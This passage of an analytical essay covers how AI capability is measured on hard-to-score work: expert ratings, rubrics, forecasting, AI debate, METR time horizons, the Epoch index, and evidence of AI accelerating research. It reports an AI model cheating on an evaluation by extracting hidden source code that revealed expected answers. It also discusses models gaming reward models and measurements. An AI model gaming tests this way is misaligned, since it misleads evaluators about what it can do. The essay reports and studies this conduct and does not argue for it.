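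The tasks also seem to require little invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component new to the research literature. Neither did the experts' submissions. Good attempts differed from bad ones mostly in how well they combined and adjusted known methods. The models also had a weakness that final scores can hide. The experts with the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck.

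Evaluators can sometimes find mistakes without knowing the right answers, by checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. If a model gives a 30% chance that a country will hold an election next year, and a 40% chance that it will hold one and the government will lose, at least one of those numbers is wrong. ACCoRD, another benchmark from Cooper and colleagues, contains nearly 14,000 consistency checks on conceptual questions. People have reviewed and approved 567 of them. A model that fails a check has certainly made a mistake, but a model can also pass with wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

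### Waiting for outcomes

An evaluator can ask a model for the probability of a future event, such as a candidate winning next year's election, and score the forecast once the result is known. One common penalty is the Brier score, $(p - x)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21, one who says 90% can expect 0.25, and one who says 100% can expect 0.30. Forecasters therefore do best by stating the probability they believe. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper.

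The wait can be short if the evaluator already knows the outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs. Chance makes the results vary, which limits how accurate predictions can be, so they repeated 24 experiments nine times each to estimate that limit. The models' accuracy is about halfway between the limit and what they would get by always predicting that the previous score won't change.

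For most research, the wait is much longer. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that only time and real-world impact can show whether a researcher has good taste, so AI judges and human preferences are no substitute. Outcomes are also a noisy measure. Suppose one researcher's projects succeed 30% of the time and another's 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test, an evaluator would need to see nearly 300 projects from each. At 100 hours per project, that is close to 60,000 hours of work in total, and the two researchers may change a great deal in that time.

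Replication, in which other researchers repeat a study, can settle some claims sooner than waiting for their consequences. In a project that reported in 2015, psychologists repeated 100 published studies. Only 36% of the repetitions gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. Replication thus revealed something that the original studies' peer reviewers couldn't see. But it requires doing much of the work again, and even a successful replication doesn't show that the finding matters. A failed one may be the fault of the people who repeated the study.

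Reddy M and Karmakar propose a way to train AI on outcomes without waiting for every one. The model states its reasoning as claims, each with a probability. A second model predicts how each claim will turn out, and this prediction supplies an immediate reward. When real outcomes arrive, they provide the final score and the data to retrain the second model. If the second model's predictions drift too far from the outcomes, the training process gives less weight to the immediate rewards and collects outcomes more often.

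Small experiments support part of the idea. When Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model to write programs using a fixed reward model, the reward rose while the programs' actual performance fell by 90%. Updating the reward model with real results for a tenth of the programs kept performance about six times as high as with the fixed one, and worked better than using the same number of verdicts from an AI judge. Real results were most useful for the answers the reward model scored highest. Testing those took about a tenth as many labels as testing answers at random. However, an alarm meant to warn when the reward model had become unreliable failed its first test.

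In all of these experiments, the "real outcome" came from running a program, which takes a moment. They don't show whether the method works when outcomes take years, as it is meant to. By the time those outcomes arrive, the model may have learned from thousands of immediate rewards that were wrong.

Reddy M and Karmakar argue that reality is the only source of reward that a model can't game. That is true of reality itself, but a model can sometimes game the measurements people take of it. For example, if a code change is scored by whether later programmers undo it, an AI can score well by writing faults that nobody notices. A forecaster who can influence events can also make a prediction come true. Some questions, such as whether a moral theory is right, never get an outcome.

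### Splitting work up, and debate between models

A judge who can't assess a long argument may still be able to assess each of its steps. Ought (2020), a research organization, designed an experiment around this idea using Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film has progressive views about gender. The expert then supported the claim with a tree of smaller claims, each with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. A judge who hasn't read the review can then consider one question at a time, such as whether a quotation supports a claim.

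Checking work part by part works best when correct parts guarantee a correct whole, as in a complete mathematical proof. Reddy M and Karmakar cite research showing that, on hard problems, rewarding each step works better than rewarding only the final answer. A film review, by contrast, can mislead even if every quotation is accurate, because the reviewer may have left out a paragraph that says the opposite.

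A judge who wrongly rejects only 2% of correct steps would reject most correct 50-step arguments. Requiring every step to be spelled out may also exclude good judgments that people can't fully explain. An experienced doctor can be right that a patient looks seriously ill without being able to list the reasons.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to find the steps that need checking. Two AI models defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments, and a judge decides which one won. The models are trained to win, and exposing an opponent's false claim helps a model win, so the judge only has to follow the points in dispute. The proposal relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

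Debate also has a theoretical basis in the complexity classes behind the P versus NP question. A judge with limited time who receives a single answer with its supporting evidence can check solutions to problems in NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much more. This result only shows what debate could achieve in principle, because real debaters don't play perfectly.

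A 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues gave some practical support for debate. AI models debated questions about stories that only the debaters had read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For weaker AI models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The debaters' advantage was that they had the text and could quote it. It is less clear whether debate helps when the judge has the same information but isn't skilled enough to use it.

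Earlier experiments with human debaters found that a dishonest debater can present an argument so long and complicated that the honest one knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. The judge then has only a vague objection to weigh against a detailed argument. Cooper and colleagues expect these "obfuscated arguments" to be at least as much of a problem in philosophy as elsewhere, which is partly why they included clarity in LMCA's ratings. However, according to Reddy M and Karmakar, Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained to convince a weaker checker wrote solutions that people found easier to check.

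In the human discussions in LMCA and TASTE, many disagreements ended quickly because somebody had misread a text or overlooked a point. Others did not end quickly, such as those over how convincing an intuition is or how well a research technique would work. This suggests that a debate between models could help a judge notice misreadings and overlooked points, but it might not help much with differences in judgment.

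Researchers can only measure whether debate leads judges to the truth on questions with known answers, like those about the stories. To use debate on questions where nobody knows the answer, they would have to assume that it works equally well there. People make the same assumption whenever they use AI judges or rubrics on work that experts can't score reliably themselves.

### How the methods compare

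The ratings in this table are rough, and much depends on how carefully people apply each method.

| Method | Cost | Speed | Resistance to gaming | Closeness to real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings and blind comparisons | High: at least 5 to 15 minutes of expert time per short argument, and often several experts | Minutes to weeks | Moderate: polish can sway experts, but a model gets few chances to practice on them | High: experts can rate almost anything, though often before they know how it turns out |
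| Rubrics with AI judges | Low once somebody has written the rubric | Seconds to minutes | Low with a fixed rubric; better with pairwise comparisons and changing criteria | Moderate: the rubric may miss unexpected strengths and flaws |
| Hidden answers | High at first: about 30 hours to build each TasteVal task, plus the experts' attempts | Seconds to days | High while the answer and tasks stay secret | Moderate: the evaluator has already chosen the problem and the measure of success |
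| Waiting for outcomes | Very low for a public forecast, very high for a replication or trial | Days to decades | High if the measured outcome is the one people care about | Highest, for questions that eventually get an answer |
| Splitting work up and debate | Moderate: each piece of work needs several checks or rounds of argument | Minutes to hours | Uncertain: debaters can expose errors or bury them in complicated arguments | Moderate: works best when people can judge the parts separately |

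## Measuring progress on tasks that are hard to score

Forecasting AI progress requires scores that are comparable across models released years apart. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to provide them. But it becomes much less precise for the strongest models, even on tasks that a program can score, and it is hard to apply to work that depends on judgment.

### How METR computes a time horizon

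Kwa and colleagues measure a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the skilled people who completed it. If one person took two hours and another took eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average is five. Failed attempts don't count, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is. AI models have no time limit, but there is a generous limit on how much text they can write.

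For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The fitting procedure finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the model's successes and failures. The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is $h$, because the formula gives one half when $t = h$. A model with $h$ = 2 hours and $\beta$ = 1 would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon, half an hour, is more useful than its 50% horizon to anyone who needs reliable work.

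The curve can also give a horizon longer than any task in the collection. With $\beta$ = 1, a model that completes 80% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 32 hours, and one that completes 90% has a horizon of 72 hours. The better model completes only one more task in ten, and nobody has tested either model on a 32-hour task. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the assumed curve produces much of the trend in METR's chart, since models' plain accuracy on one of METR's task sets is enough to produce a steady doubling trend.

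### Why the estimates get worse for the best models

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the larger collection of 228 tasks that METR adopted in January 2026. Only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the other 26. A weak model's horizon falls in the middle of the collection, with plenty of easier and harder tasks around it, but the horizon of a model that completes nearly all the shorter tasks depends mostly on the few long ones.

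Suppose a collection has ten tasks that each take 16 hours, and $\beta$ is 1. A model that completes five of them has a horizon of 16 hours. Completing six would give 24 hours, seven 37, and eight 64. If the model's true chance on each task is 50%, it will complete between three and seven of them about 89% of the time, so luck could produce estimates from 7 to 37 hours. METR's fit also uses shorter tasks, which reduces the noise, but the intervals for the best models are very wide. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that surprised Cotra in early 2026 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, going from 5 to 66 hours takes more than a year.

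Adding tasks narrows the intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval was 4.4 times the estimate with METR's older collection of 170 tasks and 2.3 times with the new one. But new tasks also change the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two collections measure slightly different things.

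Adding more tasks doesn't correct errors in the human times. If METR's estimates for the long tasks were all double the true times, the best models' horizons would also come out about twice as long, and the confidence intervals would not reflect the error. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also criticizes how METR collected the times it measured rather than estimated.

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons double every four months, the tasks have to be eight times as long a year later to keep up. The same exercise would then take 25,600 hours. Each person would spend more than six weeks on a single task, and new models might well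 come out before they finished.

METR ran into this limit in June 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had completed before, and METR (2026) concluded that it couldn't put an upper bound on the model's abilities without building more hard tasks. Relying partly on other evidence, including some from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It also noticed weaknesses that a time horizon doesn't measure. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

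Cheating also makes progress hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. Counting them as successes credits the model with tasks it didn't legitimately solve. Counting them as failures may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly, and leaving them out may remove the tasks the model found hardest.

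### METR's November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a new collection of tasks, which includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold per year. On the new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization tasks.

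Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a news report that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. That is somewhat generous, since 27 hours is a little over three eight-hour days. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, so although the longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, it is still uncertain how long those tasks take people.

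One of the judgment tasks was designing new tests of AI ability, and press accounts of the result don't quite agree. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and the summary above Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar. But both articles also quote METR as rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". By that wording, the best model narrowly met METR's standard. The staff's verdict could also be accurate, because METR might not want to use a borderline design.

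Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, the skill that LMCA tests. Naam (2026) points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal figures from OpenAI and Google are far below extrapolations of METR's chart. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move toward more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

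As Todd warns, models being worse at judgment than at programming doesn't mean their judgment is improving more slowly. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year could be fast or slow, and it can't be converted into a doubling time. The collection also has only a few judgment tasks. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

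### How progress can go unseen

A verdict of "useful" or "not useful" doesn't show improvement until the work reaches the standard. Someone who knew only that METR's staff had found none of the designs useful might therefore conclude that models hadn't improved at designing tests.

A programming test from August 2026 illustrates this. A researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from the 2018 paper that proposed debate between AI models. In the original experiment, a small neural network acts as the judge and tries to recognize a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. One debater argues for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The debaters plan their moves by simulating many ways the game could continue. A correct program has to train the judge and run the debate.

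The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met. Judged only by whether the program reproduced the experiment, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, when most succeeded. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, which could already define the digit-recognizing network. Its attempts failed in other ways, such as not training the network on so few pixels or having the debaters play at random. One of o1's three attempts was the first with a real search and a real debate. GPT-4.1 and o3 then wrote programs that looked mostly right but contained subtle errors.

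Gradual improvement can look like a jump because a single missed requirement is enough to spoil the result. Suppose a program has the same chance of meeting each of the 14 requirements, independently of the others:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8.4 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
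| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

Going from 60% to 80% meets almost three more requirements on average, but hardly any more programs work. Going from 80% to 95% meets only about two more, but raises the share of working programs from 4% to 49%. Real requirements aren't independent, since a program with no debate at all will miss several at once. Still, the pattern is similar whenever success needs many things to go right.

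Partial credit can also overstate progress. One of the subtle errors was a missing minus sign on the dishonest debater's turns, which made the two debaters cooperate instead of compete. A program with that error might meet 13 of the 14 requirements and still be useless for studying debate. It might even do harm, because it would run without crashing and someone could believe its results.

The researcher also concludes that a task can seem impossible to check only because all the attempts at it are bad. In 2023, models' programs were so far from correct that an automatic check would have found little difference between them, and nobody could have used one to train models. Once models wrote partly correct programs, the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones. The conclusion is plausible for reproducing a published experiment, since the paper describes what the program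 should do. It is less convincing for choosing a research direction, where experts can't write the list of requirements even with excellent attempts in front of them.

The evidence is also thin, covering one task with three attempts per model. A model that succeeds 20% of the time will fail three times in a row about half the time, so some of the earlier models may have been able to reproduce the experiment occasionally. The 2018 paper is also well known, and newer models may have been trained on more descriptions of it. So the evidence shows that progress can go unnoticed for years, but not how often this happens or whether it is happening now with research ideas.

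### Scores without equal units

Counting how many requirements a model meets shows whether models are improving, but it is a poor guide to how fast, because some requirements are much harder than others. A model might meet a fourth requirement just by knowing a common programming library, but have to find a missing minus sign to meet the fourteenth.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI ability has this problem. To say that AI is improving exponentially or that progress is slowing, we need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI. A higher benchmark score is usually good evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better.

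Suppose three models released a year apart score 50%, 80% and 95% on a benchmark. The score rose by 30 points in the first year and 15 in the second, so progress seems to have slowed by half. But the share of wrong answers fell 2.5-fold in the first year, from 50% to 20%, and fourfold in the second, from 20% to 5%, so progress seems to have sped up. Both descriptions are accurate, and we can't tell from the scores which one reflects what we care about, because that can depend on the use. Lewis points out that for a task like making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would transform the world, and raising it further would matter much less. For driving a car, nearly all the value is in getting the last fraction of a percent right.

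Time horizons also have this problem, even though they measure task length in hours. Getting from one-hour to two-hour tasks may take more or less improvement than getting from 100-hour to 200-hour tasks. Greenblatt, for example, argues that doublings get easier once agents can reliably recover from their mistakes. If that is right, horizons could grow faster and faster while the underlying ability improves at a constant rate.

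The objection is weaker against forecasts of a specific ability. The date when models can complete month-long software projects half the time doesn't depend on anyone's choice of units. But to predict that date by extending a trend, forecasters have to pick a scale on which they expect the trend to continue in a straight line. They usually pick one on which past progress looks straight. This is sensible, but the same data can look fairly straight on several scales and give a different date on each. The objection applies fully to claims about the speed of progress in general, such as the claim that AI is now improving twice as fast as before.

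### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Claims of that kind often rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. No single benchmark can cover years of progress, because old ones are too easy for new models and new ones are too hard for old models. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method that people also use to score school exams when students answer different questions. In its standard form, a model with ability $C$ has an expected score on a benchmark with difficulty $D$ of

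$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. METR fits essentially the same curve, but gets a task's difficulty from how long people take to do it, while the ECI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the models' scores.

Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 150, another has a difficulty of 170, and $\alpha$ is 0.2 for both. A model with an ability of 160 should then score about 88% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one. Two models that never took the same test can therefore get the same index if one scores 88% on the easier benchmark and the other scores 12% on the harder one. This only works if other models have taken both benchmarks, because the difference in difficulty is estimated from their scores.

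The index has a unit in the limited sense that each additional point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, about 1.22 when $\alpha$ is 0.2. But that factor is constant because of the assumed curve, and it doesn't answer Lewis's objection, because equal changes in the odds may not be equal improvements in anything people value.

A single number also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 164, but that Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164 on an index of software benchmarks alone. The ECI also reflects only what its benchmarks measure, and most popular benchmarks are easy to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the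 standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI.

### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

If AI speeds up AI research, progress could accelerate, so it is very important to know whether this has begun. METR investigated this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there, interviewed around 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free.

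METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks are internal, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

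To detect acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. The choice of date can matter a lot when there are few models after it. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports two such ratios that Anthropic calculated in spring 2026. When the second line began with Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. When it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

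By autumn METR had more models to fit and estimated a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers, not just Anthropic, gave 1.4, and METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's models may give the better estimate.

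Lewis objects to measures like this ratio of slopes. "Twice as fast" is accurate only if a point gained in 2026 represents as much improvement as a point gained in 2024. The ratio overstates the acceleration if points have become easier to gain, for example because developers now train more directly on the skills that benchmarks test, and understates it if points have become harder to gain.

Even if progress has accelerated, AI may not be the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration but that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take these estimates to mean that AI alone makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times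 as fast. That figure combines an uncertain measurement with what METR calls a guess, and both concern tasks with clear answers. It is unclear whether progress on harder-to-check work has also sped up.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, so the measurement can't settle whether progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic had recently written that it might reach the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models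 it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and didn't see the confidential version.

Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range, because they can't see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see which conclusions rest on redacted evidence, but they can't check whether that evidence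 supports them.

Some of the visible evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the scores of public models alone are compatible with a one-time jump when the first Mythos model appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. Including the scores of unreleased models makes the case for a lasting acceleration much stronger, but only Anthropic can test those models freely. According to Lorica, even METR didn't have unrestricted access to them.

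METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another team with the same access might have reached a different conclusion. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report, which would let more people read the evidence, but they would still need researchers who could interpret it. A second evaluator could help more by making its own estimate from Anthropic's raw data before seeing METR's estimate. If the two estimates were far apart, readers would learn how much the figure of two depends on METR's judgment.

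## How the gap affects forecasts of AI capability

Forecasters usually extrapolate from a trend on tasks that a program can score. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours on such tasks and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Three more doublings would take about 11 months and raise the longest horizon to 216 hours, or more than five 40-hour weeks. If the trend continues, AI will complete five-week projects half the time by October 2027.

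That date applies to work like METR's tasks. Anyone who applies it to AI research, or to skilled work in general, is assuming four things:

1. METR's measurements show the true trend.
2. The tasks METR measured resemble the work in the forecast.
3. Where they differ, skill at easy-to-check work carries over to the rest.
4. The trend continues.

A forecast can be roughly right despite some error in any of these. How much an error matters depends mostly on whether it affects the estimate of AI's current level or the estimate of how fast AI improves.

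### Errors in the human times

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human completion times it is based on. In Transformer, Nathan Witkin estimates that most of METR's original tasks had about three successful human attempts each, by people METR had found mainly through its employees' professional contacts. METR paid them by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most had a financial reason to go slowly. They were also new to the projects, and on problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster.

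METR replies that the trend in its measurements matters more than their level. It wrote that even if the measurements were off by a factor of ten, in under a decade agents would be able to do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, so if each doubling takes 3.6 months, agents would reach a given level only about a year later than forecast.

This reply works if the error is about the same for short and long tasks. Witkin suspects it is larger for long ones, because an expert can't save much time on a one-minute task but might save most of a day on a long one. Suppose METR is right about one-minute tasks, but its 16-hour tasks would take an expert two hours. A horizon that seemed to grow from one minute to 16 hours, which is 9.9 doublings, would have grown only to two hours, which is 6.9 doublings. An apparent doubling time of seven months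 would then really be about ten months.

Nobody has timed experts on the whole collection, so we don't know how large this effect is. Experts also may not be the right comparison. Their time is relevant to an employer who wants to replace an experienced engineer, but an employer who would otherwise hire a freelancer should look at how long a newcomer takes.

### Success rates inside AI companies

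METR's researchers list several ways their tasks differ from ordinary work. A program can score the tasks, no other people or agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, a single mistake seldom causes failure, and the environment changes little unless the agent acts. Automatic scoring alone can miss many problems, since maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed their tests.

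AI companies can avoid this problem by measuring how often agents succeed at the tasks their own researchers delegate. OpenAI did so in a November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes it, agents completed these shares of tasks without anyone stepping in:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
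|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. These rates don't fit a simple rule that AI does best where checking is easy, because programs can test a lot of code. But thorough tests of serving code may be expensive, since it has to run fast on expensive hardware, and monitoring may be easier work.

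We can roughly convert the table into time horizons with METR's curve. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two bands, the October figures give a steepness $\beta$ of about 0.66 and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The March figures give a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the horizon we get from OpenAI's October figures.

OpenAI's figures are less informative about growth. If a separate curve is fitted to each month, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. If the curve was equally steep in both months, the horizon doubled about every 3.5 months, which is as fast as METR's trend. Two bands and two dates aren't enough data to tell which estimate is right.

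Agents can be useful even when they succeed less than half the time, because a failed attempt does little harm if the researcher can spot the failure quickly and try again. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to \$23,000 worth of coding agents a day. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents.

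Google has released less information. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report for its Gemini 4 model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that humans remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. But on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, because AI can help with many steps of the research without speeding up the whole process much. Progress may also have sped up since the report, or Kavukcuoglu may have described AI's contribution more generously in an interview than Google would in a safety report.

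### Naam's critique

Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the best-known AI charts are wrong. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons and compared them with the companies' horizons at 80% success. For the same models, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

The ratios are even larger for the strongest models. The conversion gives the best models on September 1 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The curve above gives about 16 minutes for OpenAI, so the two calculations roughly agree, though both extend well below the two-hour tasks in the table.

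Naam argues that benchmark tasks are unusually clear-cut because a program must be able to score them, and that the gap is widening. According to Naam, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend.

One reply is that some delegated tasks are impossible, perhaps because the idea behind an experiment doesn't work or the agent lacks access to a system it needs. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. If $\beta$ is 1, this cuts the 80% horizon by 75% but the 50% horizon by only 30%. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon, however capable it was.

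Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap at 80% success, but they explain slower growth less easily, because a constant share of impossible tasks shortens every model's horizon by the same factor.

Changes in what researchers delegate might explain the slower growth. *Research acceleration* (2026), a September OpenAI report with the same main title as the November one, found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, and four in five tasks are routine. The overall success rate is 68%. The agents then improve to 90% on routine tasks and 40% on hard ones, and researchers respond by delegating as many hard tasks as routine ones. Overall success falls to 65%, even though the agents got better at both kinds.

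The bias can also go the other way. The Rundown AI points out that researchers may have learned to delegate the tasks agents are good at, which would raise success rates without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI could separate better delegation from better agents by giving each new model the same saved sample of tasks from one month.

The choice of index matters too. Naam's 26.7-hour horizon is at 80% success, but METR's best measured horizon in November was about the same length at only 50% success. With a $\beta$ of 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of just under 7 hours. That is about 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, whereas Naam's figure is about 133 times. METR's new tasks are harder than its old ones, so the comparison isn't exact, but some of the 133-fold gap probably comes from the conversion. Lewis argues that a point on such an index doesn't always represent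 the same amount of improvement, so there is no reason to expect it to convert into a fixed number of doublings.

Naam also had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead. OpenAI's success rates count only tasks that agents finished without human help. In the months before the September report, people had intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, agents completed more than 70% of such tasks when people could help.

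Other features of the data probably make the agents look better than they are. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Those tasks are probably harder to check than average, so even data from real research can overrepresent work that is easy to check.

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the gap much lower than Naam does. In March 2026, he thought horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and the gap wasn't growing quickly. OpenAI's figures suggest that the gap is larger, but they don't show it growing at 50% success. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14 times OpenAI's internal horizon in March, and its 27-hour estimate in November was about 12 times OpenAI's in October.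 These ratios mix companies and sets of tasks, and the 12-hour estimate is very uncertain.

Naam is therefore right that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of task an agent can reliably do at work. The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker.

### Skill on work that is hard to check

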